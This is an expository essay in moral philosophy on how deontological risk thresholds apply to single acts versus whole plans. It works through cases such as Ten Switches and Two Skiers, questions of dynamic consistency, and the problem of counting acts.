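# Judging Risky Acts One by One or as a Whole Plan: Moral Constraints and Sequences of Small Risks

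## What does it mean to judge a risky act alone or as part of a plan?

A moral constraint is a prohibition on a kind of act, such as killing an innocent person, that holds even when the act would produce more good. Constraints are easiest to state for someone who knows exactly what an act will do, but people rarely know that. Driving to the shops carries a small chance of killing a pedestrian, and a jury that convicts on strong evidence may still punish an innocent person. So anyone who believes in constraints needs a view about how large a risk of breaking one is too large. They also need to decide whether to measure that risk for a single act, such as one drive or one verdict, or for a whole series, such as a lifetime of driving or all the verdicts a court will hand down.

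Act-by-act evaluation judges each act by its own risk and benefit, while plan-level evaluation judges a whole sequence of acts by its total risk and benefit. The two can give different verdicts because many small risks can add up to a large one. A rule that permits small risks but forbids large ones may then permit every act in a sequence while forbidding the sequence as a whole. Moral philosophers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, using ideas from decision theory, the study of how to choose well with incomplete information.

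### Constraints, absolute and moderate

Constraints belong to deontology, the family of moral theories on which some choices are wrong however good their effects. On the rival family, consequentialism, whether a choice is right depends on its outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) illustrates the difference with a standard case called Transplant. Five people in a hospital will die unless each receives a new organ, and their surgeon could save them all by killing one healthy patient for organs. If nothing else is at stake, consequentialism implies that the surgeon should kill the patient, while deontologists hold that the surgeon must not.

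A constraint against killing forbids an agent to kill even to prevent several other killings. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, gave the example of a mob on the rampage over a crime. Punishing someone known to be innocent might calm the mob and so prevent many worse violations of rights. Someone whose goal was to minimise violations would have to punish the innocent person, but someone who treats rights as constraints on action may not. Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, turns the same idea into a test. A theory contains a constraint if it would not have an agent perform one act of a bad kind to prevent several later acts of that kind.

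Absolutism is the view that some constraints may never be broken, however much good is at stake. Moderate deontologists (also called threshold deontologists) think that constraints may be broken when the alternative is bad enough, so torturing an innocent person might be wrong to save two lives but permissible to save a thousand. Nozick left open whether constraints may be broken to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". The moderate's threshold is an amount of good, whereas a risk threshold, which matters much more in what follows, is the probability of breaking a constraint above which an act is wrong whatever its benefits.

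Absolutists feel the conflict between acts and plans most sharply, since no benefit can make up for a plan's excess risk. Moderates who adopt a risk threshold meet it too, whenever the good at stake falls short of what would override the constraint. (Other moderates do without a risk threshold and give each constraint a finite weight.)

### Wrong on the facts and wrong on the evidence

Whether an act is wrong can depend on whether we judge it by the facts or by what the agent had to go on. Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* describes a firefighter who starts a controlled burn in the morning to reduce the danger of wildfire. In the afternoon the wind turns and blows the fire towards a town. Starting the burn was wrong on the facts, but it may have been permissible on the firefighter's evidence if nothing that morning suggested the wind would change. Philosophers call the first standard objective or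 fact-relative. They call the second subjective or belief-relative when it depends on what the agent believes, and evidence-relative when it depends on what the agent's evidence supports. A judgement is ex ante if it rests on what the agent knows before the uncertainty resolves, and ex post if it rests on what the agent learns or what happens afterwards.

An uncertain agent should consider how bad a possible mistake would be as well as how likely it is, rather than simply doing whatever is most likely to be right on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* starts with a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why. Jill, a physician, can treat a patient's minor skin complaint with drug A, which will probably relieve it without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but Jill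 cannot tell which is which. She plainly ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that the right drug on the facts is B or C. Similarly, an act that will most probably break no constraint can still be wrong because of the chance that it will break one.

Rules for risky acts therefore aim at the evidence-relative standard. A driver can use "Do not in fact kill anyone" to judge a drive to the shops afterward, but not to decide whether to set off.

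### Three rules for a risky act

Let *p* be the probability, on the agent's evidence, that an act breaks a constraint. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, considers three rules that an absolutist might adopt:

- **The any-risk rule.** The act is wrong, whatever its benefits, whenever *p* is above 0.
- **The certainty rule.** The act is wrong, whatever its benefits, only when *p* is 1. Below that, benefits count.
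- **The threshold rule.** There is a risk threshold *t*, somewhere between 0 and 1. When *p* is above *t*, the act is wrong whatever its benefits. When *p* is below *t*, a large enough benefit can make it permissible.

The any-risk rule forbids nearly everything. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that even making toast carries some risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Huemer observes that almost anything a person does might break a forgotten promise. And if punishing the innocent is absolutely wrong, the any-risk rule would require courts to acquit everyone, because no trial can establish guilt with certainty.

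The certainty rule fails in the opposite direction. Almost nothing has a probability of exactly 1, so the constraint almost never applies. Someone who fires a gun at a stranger's head can always cite the chance that it will jam. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, compresses the trouble into a dilemma: if any risk of a violation rules an act out, nothing is permissible, and if only certainty does, everything is. (Tenenbaum's own way out is to deny that deontologists need to multiply probabilities by values at all. Deontological rules apply to intentional acts, on this view, and risk changes which act the agent is performing.)

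An absolutist who limits the constraint to intended harm has far fewer risky acts to worry about, but this does not seem to rescue the any-risk rule. The doctrine of double effect, from Catholic moral theology, forbids intending harm to the innocent but is more lenient towards harm that an agent foresees without intending. If people can be certain of their own intentions, making toast carries no risk of breaking a constraint on intended harm. Huemer doubts that people can be so certain. His better objection is that a soldier may fully intend to kill the person in the gunsight and be unsure whether that person is a combatant. The absolutist must then say how sure the soldier has to be, and faces the same three rules again.

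Another response is to give up absolutism. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy accepts that every imposed risk infringes someone's rights, but holds that infringing a right is permissible when the reasons are strong enough. Smith objects that the reasons for making toast are trivial, so a right they can override cannot be worth much.

That leaves the threshold rule, on which much of the recent literature has concentrated. It fits ordinary judgement fairly well, since it permits driving a friend to the airport and forbids firing into a crowd. The requirement that an act below the threshold *t* have a large enough benefit matters as much as the threshold itself. Smith imagines someone who picks one revolver at random from a hundred thousand, only one of which holds a bullet, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping neighbour for fun. The risk could be below any threshold we chose,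 yet the act is still outrageous. This is a real difficulty for the claim that people have a right only against risks above a threshold. Huemer's version of the rule is less vulnerable because it includes the benefit requirement, and an absolutist need not count amusement as a large enough benefit.

The usual complaint about the threshold rule is that any value of *t* looks arbitrary. Tarsney asks why a 27% chance of breaking a promise should leave an agent free to go to a football game when a 28% chance strictly forbids it. Tarsney answers with an argument from decision theory that puts the threshold at 50% in the simplest cases. But any threshold below 1, however well justified, can permit each act in a series whose combined risk exceeds the threshold.

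### How the question arose

Both problems already appear in Nozick's 1974 book. Its section "Risk" opens with acts that are each too unlikely to cause harm for anyone to fear them, but that together carry a significant probability of harm. Nozick thought banning all of them would be needlessly strict, because some could go ahead without ill effect. But someone has to decide which ones, and in a society without a central authority nobody has the standing to do so.

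Nozick then asked how small the probability of violating someone's rights can be for an act to still count as a rights violation. Perhaps an act crosses the line when its expected harm, the probability of the harm multiplied by its size, reaches some fixed value. Natural-rights theorists cannot easily accept this, because they hold that stealing even a penny or a pin violates the owner's rights. Since they set no minimum size for certain harms, they have no basis for deriving a minimum for merely possible ones. In a footnote, Nozick suggested that it might be a mistake to demand a line at all, because any cutoff on a continuous scale of probability, other than 0 or 1, is bound to look arbitrary. Nozick offered no worked-out alternative.

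Von Magnus (1983), in *Rights and risks*, considered the question in workplace and product safety. The article criticized the philosopher Alan Gewirth's attempt to base a theory of acceptable risk on the individual's right not to be harmed by other people's risky activities. Von Magnus concluded that no simple rights-based theory would work, and doubted that a simple utilitarian one would either. Huemer credits the article with an early form of the argument that acts that each fall below a threshold can together exceed it.

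McKerlie (1986), in *Rights and Risk*, thought that Nozick's argument could be answered, but that rights theories still could not handle risk because they test acts against the claims of separate individuals. A note discusses the case closest to the present subject, "repeated non-offenses", which the philosopher David Lewis suggested to McKerlie. In this case, one person performs a series of risky acts, each below the permitted level of risk, which together put a single victim at high risk. In a companion case, "conspiracies", different people perform the acts. McKerlie regarded both as the lesser problem. They arise because rights theories test particular acts by particular people, and McKerlie found it easier to argue that such cases do infringe rights.

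Twenty years later, that lesser problem became central when Jackson and Smith (2006) used it to argue against absolutism in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. In their case of Two Skiers, shooting either of two possibly innocent people alone falls within the threshold, but shooting both exceeds it. Most of the later debate responds to that article.

### Plans and their total risk

It helps to draw the agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. The agent picks the branch at each choice point, while chance determines the branch at each chance point, with stated probabilities. A plan specifies in advance which branch the agent will take at every choice point they might reach. In act-by-act evaluation, we consider what each branch leaving a single choice point adds by itself. In plan-level evaluation, we consider everything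 the plan might lead to from the start of the tree.

Suppose a plan contains *n* acts, each with the same probability *p* of breaking a constraint, and suppose the risks are independent, meaning that the result of one act has no bearing on the others. A single act avoids breaking the constraint with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* acts avoid it with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability that at least one of them breaks the constraint is whatever remains:

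1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *n* independent acts each have a probability *p* of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is slightly less than *n* times *p* when both are small, because adding the risks double-counts the cases in which two acts go wrong. As *n* grows, the total risk approaches 1, however small *p* is. For example, a million independent risks of one in a million give a total risk of just under two in three.

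The chance that a series of risky acts kills someone depends partly on whether the risks are independent. If ten acts shared a hidden fault that made either all of them lethal or none, the chance of at least one death would be no greater for ten acts than for one.

### Ten Switches

In our running example, an agent faces ten switches, one after another, and knows from the start that all ten are coming. Pulling the fourth or seventh switch saves fifty people who would otherwise die, and pulling any of the others saves ten. Each pull also has an independent 2% chance of killing a bystander, a different one each time, so no individual faces a risk above 2%. The agent learns only at the end whether anyone has died. Killing a bystander would break a constraint even though the agent does not intend it, and the risk threshold *t* is 5%. That threshold is far higher than most people would accept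 in real life (the Stanford Encyclopedia uses 0.1% as an illustration), but round numbers make the arithmetic easier.

Taken singly, every switch passes the threshold rule. Its risk is 2%, well under 5%, and saving at least ten people is a large benefit. The totals for a few of the possible plans look like this:

| Switches pulled | People saved | Chance of killing at least one bystander |
|---|---|---|
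| None | 0 | 0% |
| First and second | 20 | 3.96% |
| Fourth and seventh | 100 | 3.96% |
| First, second and third | 30 | 5.88% |
| All ten | 180 | 18.3% |

The combined risk stays below the threshold with two switches but exceeds it with three. Raising the threshold would only delay this. If *t* were 50%, the thirty-fifth such switch would take the combined risk over it.

With ten switches to pull or leave, there are 1,024 possible combinations. Act-by-act evaluation permits all of them. If the threshold applies to whole plans, only the 56 combinations with two or fewer pulls are permissible, and the best of these is to pull only the fourth and seventh switches. An agent who instead pulls the first two has saved twenty people at a total risk of 3.96%, with eight switches still to come, two of which would save fifty people each.

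## How can permitted acts add up to a forbidden plan?

If each act is a little riskier than a pull in Ten Switches, two permitted acts are enough to make a forbidden plan. Jackson and Smith's Two Skiers is a case of this kind.

### Two Skiers

Two skiers are heading down a mountain by different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten innocent people. An agent with a rifle can save each group only by shooting the skier who threatens it. Each skier may be trying to kill the people below or may not know they are there. Tarsney, who sets out the case in full, supposes that the agent accepts an absolutist theory. On this theory, one ought to kill a deliberate attacker to save the victims, but must never kill an innocent person who endangers others unwittingly. The agent thinks the two skiers are equally likely to be innocent, and the two probabilities are independent.

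Suppose each skier has a 4% chance of being innocent, and the risk threshold is 5%. The conflict then takes four steps:

1. Shooting the first skier has a 4% chance of killing an innocent person. That is below the threshold and the shot saves ten people, so the agent ought to take it.
2. Shooting the second skier has the same risk and the same benefit. The first shot makes no difference to what the second skier intends or to where the second avalanche will go, so the agent ought to take the second shot as well, whatever happened with the first.
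3. Shooting both avoids killing an innocent person only if both skiers are guilty, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16%. The chance of killing at least one innocent person is therefore 7.84%.
4. Since 7.84% is above the threshold, the agent must not shoot both, even to save twenty people.

The fourth step assumes that killing an attacker and an innocent person together breaks the constraint just as killing the innocent person alone would. An absolutist can hardly deny this, because the extra ten people saved are the kind of benefit that absolutists don't weigh against the constraint.

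The same problem arises with risks other than 4%. With a 5% threshold, two acts are enough to exceed it whenever each carries a risk between about 2.53% and 5%. Smaller risks require more acts. If each risk is one in a thousand, it takes 52. The argument also doesn't depend much on the skiers. Huemer notes that many absolutists, among them the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, would not agree that killing an innocent threat is wrong, so he prefers to argue from the wrongness of punishing innocent people, which is much less controversial.

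It matters that the agent *ought* to take each shot. If each shot is a duty and the pair is forbidden, the agent will do wrong whatever happens, because shooting both breaks the prohibition and shooting one or neither leaves a duty undone. If each shot is merely permissible, the agent can shoot one skier without doing wrong. Ten Switches is the milder kind of case, since the threshold rule permits the pulls but doesn't require them.

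### Two rights and two wrongs

Such cases violate a principle that Huemer calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong, also known as the principle of agglomeration. Under this principle, if A is appropriate whether or not the agent does B, and B is appropriate whether or not the agent does A, then doing both is appropriate. Huemer uses "appropriate" broadly to cover both merely permissible acts and the best available ones.

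A companion principle, Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right, replaces "appropriate" with "inappropriate" throughout. Thresholds violate it when the overriding reason is a reason to do something. Huemer imagines a donor who believes that one artistic masterpiece is worth more than any amount of relief for people whose lives are barely worth living. The donor has $20,000, and two struggling artists each need $10,000 to go on working. If supported, each has a slightly less than *t* chance of producing a masterpiece, so each gift considered alone would do more good relieving poverty. But the two gifts together have a chance above *t* of producing a masterpiece, which makes supporting both artists better than any amount of poverty relief. The same problem can therefore arise for any view that gives some consideration infinite weight above a cutoff in probability, even if the view includes no constraints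 and isn't deontological.

The words "whether or not" keep the agglomeration principle from being obviously false. In Huemer's case of Bomb Squad, Susan has to defuse a bomb. Cutting either the red wire or the blue wire alone will defuse it, but cutting both will make it explode, killing her and several others. This refutes the simple claim that any two appropriate acts are appropriate together. It does not refute Huemer's principle, which covers only acts that are each appropriate whether or not the other is performed. Cutting the red wire is appropriate only if Susan does not also cut the blue one.

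In Two Skiers, each shot has the same chance of killing an innocent person, and saves the same ten people, whatever the agent does about the other skier. A defender of the threshold can still insist that the shots depend on each other *morally*, so that the second is permissible only if the agent has not taken the first. Two Skiers would then be like Bomb Squad, and agglomeration would still hold. But because of the bomb's wiring, the first cut in Bomb Squad changes what the second will do, whereas the first shot in Two Skiers changes only the agent's record.

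### Conflicts at one time and conflicts over time

Agglomeration does not depend on time. Suppose the agent had to set all ten switches at the same instant. Each switch would still carry a 2% risk, and turning on all ten would still carry an 18.3% risk. A threshold that applies both to each switch and to the whole set would permit turning on each switch but forbid turning on all ten. The agent would have no later chance to reconsider, so no failure of willpower or foresight is involved.

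Dynamic inconsistency is a disagreement between the verdict on a plan at the outset and the verdicts on its steps as they come, so it needs a sequence. But it can occur without any acts to add together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes people who prefer a large later reward to a small earlier one while both are far off, then switch when the small one is close. They have changed their verdict on a single choice.

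The two problems need different solutions. An agent who could commit to a plan before reaching the first switch would avoid dynamic inconsistency, but would still need to know whether to apply the threshold to the whole panel or to each switch.

### Four assumptions that cannot all be true

When the switches come one after another, the conflict can be made exact. Four assumptions are involved:

- Risk threshold: the threshold rule is correct, with *t* at 5%.
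- Reduction: a plan is permissible exactly when a single act with the same risks and benefits would be.
- Separability: what the agent may do at a switch depends only on what can still happen, not on what the agent has already done or risked.
- Dynamic consistency: if a plan is wrong at the outset, at least one of its steps is wrong when the agent comes to it.

The plan to pull all ten switches has an 18.3% chance of killing someone. A single act with that risk would be wrong by the threshold, so by reduction the plan is wrong from the outset.

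Suppose an agent reaches a later switch after pulling all the earlier ones. Any harm from those pulls is now beyond the agent's control. By separability, the agent should judge the remaining switches as if the series began here. One available plan is to pull only this switch, which has a 2% risk and saves at least ten people. A single act with that risk and benefit would be permissible, so by reduction the plan is too, and the agent may begin it by pulling the switch.

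The same reasoning applies to all ten switches. Each step of the plan is therefore permissible when the agent comes to it, although the plan was wrong at the outset. This contradicts dynamic consistency, so at least one of the four assumptions is false.

Myopic choice, which means choosing what looks permitted now without predicting one's own later choices, turns the contradiction into behaviour. Suppose that at each switch the agent resolves to pull this one and the next one, and then stop:

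| Switch reached | Plan adopted there | Risk of that plan | Total risk after pulling this switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pull 1 and 2, then stop | 3.96% | 2% |
| 2 | Pull 2 and 3, then stop | 3.96% | 3.96% |
| 3 | Pull 3 and 4, then stop | 3.96% | 5.88% |
| 6 | Pull 6 and 7, then stop | 3.96% | 11.4% |
| 9 | Pull 9 and 10, then stop | 3.96% | 16.6% |
| 10 | Pull 10 | 2% | 18.3% |

Every plan in the second column is permissible when judged afresh, and the agent sincerely intends to stop each time. But whenever the agent plans again, they postpone stopping by one switch, even though they have learned nothing that could justify the change.

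Always choosing the *best* permissible plan, rather than any permissible one, reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. An agent who did so would leave the first three switches alone, because the best plan is to pull only the fourth and seventh. But after pulling the fourth, the agent may again plan two pulls, the seventh and any one of the others. After pulling the seventh, the agent may plan two more. Depending on how the agent breaks ties, it will pull between four and seven switches, with a total risk between 7.8% and 13.2%.

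The argument has the same structure as a well-known one about preferences. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson imagine someone who prefers *g* to *f* before learning whether some event has happened, but who would prefer *f* to *g* after learning either that it had or that it had not. By reduction, this person should plan to choose *g* whether or not the event happened. By separability (which Bradley and Stefánsson call Consequentialism, though it is unrelated to the moral theory of that name), the person should choose *f* after finding out. A myopic chooser will then depart from the plan whatever they learn.

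### Which assumption to give up

Any three of the four assumptions can be true together, so rejecting any one removes the contradiction. The main replies differ in which assumption to reject.

Huemer rejects the threshold. If breaking a constraint counts against an act with some large but finite weight, a 2% chance of breaking it can count with 2% of that weight, so no threshold is needed. This view gives up absolutism altogether. In *Morality, Uncertainty*, Lee-Stronach proves a related impossibility result for theories that forbid a risky act solely because of its own possible outcomes and their probabilities. The result does not rule out other forms of absolutism.

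One can also keep a threshold but apply it to each person's chance of being wronged, rather than to the chance that *anyone* is wronged. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, Individualism, and Uncertainty*, argue that Jackson and Smith's dilemmas disappear if a constraint rests on what each individual is entitled to object to. Neither skier faces more than a 4% risk of being killed while innocent, so neither has a stronger objection to the pair of shots than to one of them. Pulling all ten switches would likewise be acceptable, since no bystander faces more than a 2% risk. The conflict returns if the same bystander is at risk from every pull.

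Tarsney gives up reduction in favor of Minimalism, the view that a threshold applies only to the options within a single choice. A series of choices has no risk profile of its own for a threshold to apply to, and its moral status, if it has any, comes from its members. So if each pull is permissible, pulling all ten is permissible too, even though a single act with an 18.3% risk would be wrong. This is harder to accept for longer series, since Minimalism would permit two hundred such pulls, with a 98% chance of killing at least one person. Its verdicts also depend heavily on what counts as a single choice, as in a variant of Two Skiers where one bullet would hit both skiers.

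A third group of replies gives up separability, so that what an agent may do now depends partly on the past. The agent might keep a running total of risk, so that the third pull is wrong because of the first two, or might adopt a plan at the outset and keep to it (resolute choice). Lazar (2016), in *Anton's Game*, includes "the morality of sunk costs" among the questions that repeated risky decisions raise for deontologists. Economists usually advise ignoring sunk costs, which no later choice can recover, and past risks look much the same. Tarsney finds it implausible that one person could be forbidden to take a risk that another may take, simply because the first has used up more of a lifetime "moral risk budget".

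But separability can be questioned. Bradley and Stefánsson discuss a case from the economist Peter Diamond in which someone must give a single indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people, and tosses a coin to be fair. After the toss, the good can still go to either person, so if only the future mattered, fairness would seem to demand another toss, and then another. It is sensible to stop after the first toss because both people have already had their chance. So at least some past chances matter to what one should do now. It is less clear whether past risks to *other* bystanders matter in the same way. The loser of the toss had a chance at the good, which bears on the loser's present complaint, but the risk to the first bystander neither helps nor harms the third.

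The remaining option is to keep the threshold, reduction and separability, and accept dynamic inconsistency. Whether that is tolerable depends partly on the kind of inconsistency.

### When new information arrives

In Ten Switches, the agent carries out a forbidden plan through permissible steps. A plan can also be permissible at the outset but include a step that turns out to be wrong.

Schwarz's blog post on causal decision theory, *More on dynamic consistency in CDT*, offers useful terms for distinguishing the two. A plan is choosable if it would be rational to pick it from a list of whole plans, and implementable if each of its acts would be rational to choose when the time came. If we read "rational" as "permissible", pulling all ten switches is implementable but not choosable. The post itself discusses the converse principle, that every choosable plan is implementable, in sequences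 where the agent receives no relevant information between choices.

That converse principle can fail for a risk threshold when the agent gets new information before acting. Suppose the fourth switch has a warning light that comes on shortly before the agent must act. The light has a one in ten chance of showing red, in which case pulling the switch has a 20% chance of killing the bystander. Otherwise it shows green and pulling is safe. Before the light comes on, the risk of pulling is one tenth of 20%, which is 2%, as in the original case. So the plan of pulling the fourth switch whatever the light shows is permissible at the outset, because it is certain to save fifty people at a risk well below the threshold. But if the light shows red, pulling the switch carries a 20% risk, and the agent must not pull it.

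The reverse cannot happen with a single act. If the risk would be below 5% whatever the agent learned, it is already below 5%, because the risk before the news is an average of the possible risks after it, weighted by how likely each piece of news is. This limit does not apply to Ten Switches, because its risks accumulate across acts rather than averaging out across possible pieces of news.

The warning light creates a problem if the agent can cover it. People ought to change their plans when they learn that something is dangerous, so a sensible agent who will see the light would plan from the start to pull the switch only on green. But an agent who doesn't look may pull the switch and is certain to save all fifty people, while looking brings a one in ten chance that the rescue will be forbidden. An agent who cares about saving people and wants to stay within the rule therefore has a reason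 not to look. Bradley and Stefánsson mention aversion to information as one of the symptoms that critics cite when they call certain preferences irrational. Here it seems worse than irrational, because a bystander may be harmed as a result of the agent's ignorance. Trolley cases in which the potential victims are hidden in suitcases raise a similar worry about learning who will be harmed.

### Irrational, immoral or merely awkward?

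The standard way to show that a pattern of choice is irrational is to show that it leads to a sure loss. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Alex prefers computer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar for each improvement. Starting with C and $100, Alex trades for B, then A, then C again, and ends up with the same type of computer and $97.

An agent who pulls all ten switches suffers no such loss. This plan involves more risk than any other but also saves more people, so no alternative is better in both respects. If anything has gone wrong, the mistake is a moral one, because the ten acts were forbidden as a whole.

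In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu argues that conflicts between verdicts on single acts and verdicts on whole sequences are too common to refute a theory by themselves. Wu is answering the philosopher Joe Horton, who argues against the view that no number of headaches can outweigh a death. In Horton's main case, someone walks down a corridor past a vast number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery whose winner will be killed. A single press looks as innocent as driving to the shops for aspirin. But pressing every button hands out all the tickets, so someone is certain to die for the sake of curing headaches.

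Wu points out that even if each press is permissible, we need further principles to conclude that the outcome of pressing them all is permissible, and that the same principles cause trouble elsewhere. Suppose someone has no preference between coffee and tea, even when a dollar is added to either one. On Monday this person can have either tea or coffee with a dollar. On Tuesday the options are coffee or tea with a dollar. It seems permissible to take the tea on Monday and the coffee on Tuesday. But the opposite choices would have given the person the same two drinks and two dollars.

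Wu argues that we are mixing two ways of evaluating choices over time. In one, we consider what the present choice will affect, and in the other, we look for the best sequence of choices. Each makes sense on its own, and in ordinary cases both give the same answer, so people rarely notice that they are using both. I think this answers the charge that thresholds are uniquely incoherent. It is less helpful to someone at the third switch, who needs to know *which* perspective to adopt. Wu allows that this may differ from case to case, and for a risk threshold it presumably depends on why the risk was objectionable.

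Demanding consistency creates a problem for deontologists too. In *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, Côté (2021) argues from widely accepted consistency constraints on choice that people have a duty to violate a few rights when this is necessary to prevent themselves from later violating more rights that are at least as important. Tarsney takes the opposite view, applying the test for a constraint to the agent's own later violations as well as to other people's. Anyone who shares Tarsney's judgement and accepts Côté's argument as valid has a reason to doubt the consistency constraints. An absolutist who insists on those constraints in Ten Switches should be ready to accept them in Côté's argument too.

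When the single acts are merely permitted, the conflict seems more awkward than disastrous. The agent in Ten Switches can satisfy the threshold at both levels by pulling only the fourth and seventh switches. The rule for single acts permits pulling more but does not require it. In Two Skiers, the agent cannot avoid the conflict, because the agent has a duty to take each shot and a duty not to take both. An absolutist therefore has good reason to say that an act below the threshold is permissible rather than required, even though this means that the agent is also permitted to stand by while ten people die.

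## What counts as one act?

In Ten Switches, the agent stays within the threshold rule if each pull counts as a separate act, because each carries a 2% risk and the threshold is 5%. Now suppose an electrician adds a master switch that has the same effect as pulling the other ten. Pulling it once carries an 18.3% risk, far above the threshold. Yet the bystanders face the same danger either way, and the same 180 people survive. So we can't apply a threshold on acts until we have a way of counting them.

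Joining acts can turn permissible acts into a forbidden one, and splitting does the reverse. Suppose an act has a total risk *R* of breaking a constraint, and the agent replaces it with *n* equally risky, independent steps that together carry the same risk. Each step then has a risk of:

1 − ⁿ√(1 − *R*)

This shrinks towards 0 as *n* grows, for any *R* below 1. Even an act that is 99% likely to kill someone splits into ninety steps that each carry a risk of just under 5%.

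In Tenenbaum's version, someone fires a six-chamber revolver with four bullets in it at Mary, which has about a 66.7% chance of shooting her. Firing six revolvers with one bullet each (66.5%) would be no better, nor would firing 220 guns that each have two hundred chambers and one bullet (66.8%). Yet each of those 220 shots carries a risk of only 0.5%. If each one also saved ten people, a 5% risk threshold applied to each act separately would permit them all.

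### Splitting the possibilities

Splitting a risk can cause trouble even when there is plainly only one act. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, considers rules under which an agent ignores any state, meaning any way the world might be, whose probability is too low. Two military commanders, Boris and Doris, have an absolute duty not to kill civilians, and both ignore states with a probability below 0.3%. They want to test identical missiles, each with a 0.4% chance of malfunctioning and hitting a building. If Boris's missile malfunctions, it will hit a building with 100 people inside. He cannot ignore a 0.4% chance, so he must not run the test. If Doris's missile malfunctions, it will hit one of two buildings, one with 99 people inside and the other with 101. Each of those states has a probability of 0.2%, so she ignores both and may run the test.

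The number of buildings shouldn't matter this much. If an act can go wrong in enough different ways, the same rule would let an agent ignore a risk of any size.

Lowering the threshold when there are more states does not help. A third commander, Morris, has a missile with slightly less than a 0.3% chance of malfunctioning, so he may test it. Someone then offers him a prize for a successful test, drawn at random from a very large number of different prizes. Each successful outcome is now also too improbable to count. A threshold low enough to include these outcomes would also include the malfunction, so the offer of a prize would make the test forbidden.

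Barrington's remedy is to look at the act's total probability of breaking the duty, whatever the number of states. The threshold rule in Ten Switches already works this way, and it treats Boris and Doris alike. But to apply it, we must first decide which act's probability to total. Another of Barrington's cases shows that this choice can change the verdict. An agent could prevent many deaths by firing a gun at Amber. The gun has a hundred chambers, 99 of them loaded, so firing it is plainly forbidden. But suppose the agent first tosses five coins and fires only if they all land heads. The chance of killing Amber falls to 3.1%, so a 5% threshold would permit the gamble if enough lives were at stake.

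If the tosses and the shot are one act, its risk is 3.1%. If they are separate acts, an agent who has just seen five heads faces a 99% risk and must not fire. Joining the acts therefore makes the killing easier to permit here, but harder in Ten Switches. So always treating the acts as one would not always be the cautious choice.

### One act or four?

Philosophers have argued for decades about how to count acts. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, traces the debate to a question from Anscombe. A man moves his arm, and by doing so he operates a pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there. Is he performing four actions or one? Anscombe answered one, because in these circumstances moving his arm *is* poisoning the household.

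The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the same answer about someone who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unwittingly alerts a prowler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains that Davidson identified actions with bodily movements, which we can also describe by their effects. Alerting the prowler is therefore the same action as flipping the switch, although the person does only the latter intentionally.

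In *Action and Crime*, Goldman defends the opposite view. Ned plays the piano, which sends Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. Ned's playing caused Molly to wake up, but it seems false that his putting Dolly to sleep did. If playing the piano and putting Dolly to sleep were the same act, they would have the same effects. So they must be different acts, and waking Molly is a third. Critics complain that this turns a single tender kiss on the cheek into several kisses. Goldman replies that there are several acts but only one *kissing*, because each act is an instance of exactly one type, and kissing someone tenderly is a different type of act from simply kissing them.

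How we count acts can matter in practice. Pfeifer repeats a newspaper story about a woman who shot her boyfriend. She received ten years for manslaughter, seven for possessing a deadly weapon, and another seven for possessing it with intent to injure. If possessing the weapon and possessing it with intent to injure were one action, it is puzzling that she committed two crimes.

But neither view provides a suitable unit for the threshold. If acts are bodily movements, flipping the master switch is one act and flipping the separate switches is ten, so the verdict depends on the wiring. Movements also have no natural size. Anscombe's poisoner works the pump handle up and down, and we could count each stroke as one act, or the whole morning's pumping.

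Goldman's fine-grained view gives us too many acts to evaluate. Someone who pulls the master switch endangers the first bystander, endangers the second, and exposes ten people to an 18.3% chance that at least one of them will die. These seem to be different acts on his view, and the threshold permits some of them and forbids another. We would still have to decide which act determines whether pulling the switch is permissible.

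The debate is of limited help because Anscombe's question is about several descriptions of the same behaviour, whereas in Ten Switches we need to know how much behaviour to judge at once. Settling the first question either way would not answer the second.

A more promising idea is to use morality to count acts. Maher, in *Action Individuation*, argues that an action's normative role, meaning what licenses it and what it licenses, distinguishes it from other actions. This may be right about actions in general, but it looks circular here. We wanted to count the acts to find out which ones the threshold permits, so we can hardly use those permissions to count them.

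### Choices as the unit

Tarsney's Minimalism separates acts by choice instead of by movement. A simple option is something the agent can do within a single choice. Its moral status depends on how its prospects, meaning the values and probabilities of its possible outcomes, compare with those of the other options in that choice. A compound option is a set or sequence of simple options from different choices, and any moral status it has comes from those simple options through the ordinary logic of obligation.

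The argument for this starts from Tarsney's view that an agent must not break a constraint even to prevent their own later violations of it. If lying now were the only way to avoid certainly telling five equally bad lies later, the agent still ought not to lie. Deontological assessment is therefore tied to the present choice as well as to the agent, and a sequence of choices has no overall value to which a threshold could apply.

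Tarsney calls this a very rough argument, and it has a gap. The lying example shows that a better total cannot justify breaking a constraint now. A deontologist could consistently accept that and still hold that a bad total can sometimes condemn a series of acts that are each permissible.

Minimalism also needs to explain what makes something a single choice. Suppose the agent in Two Skiers is a good enough shot to send one bullet through both skiers. With the 4% risks used earlier, that single shot has a 7.84% chance of killing an innocent person, which is above the threshold. It would be odd to permit shooting both skiers only if the agent uses two bullets. Tarsney replies that the agent still faces two choices, one about each skier, and carries out both with a single movement.

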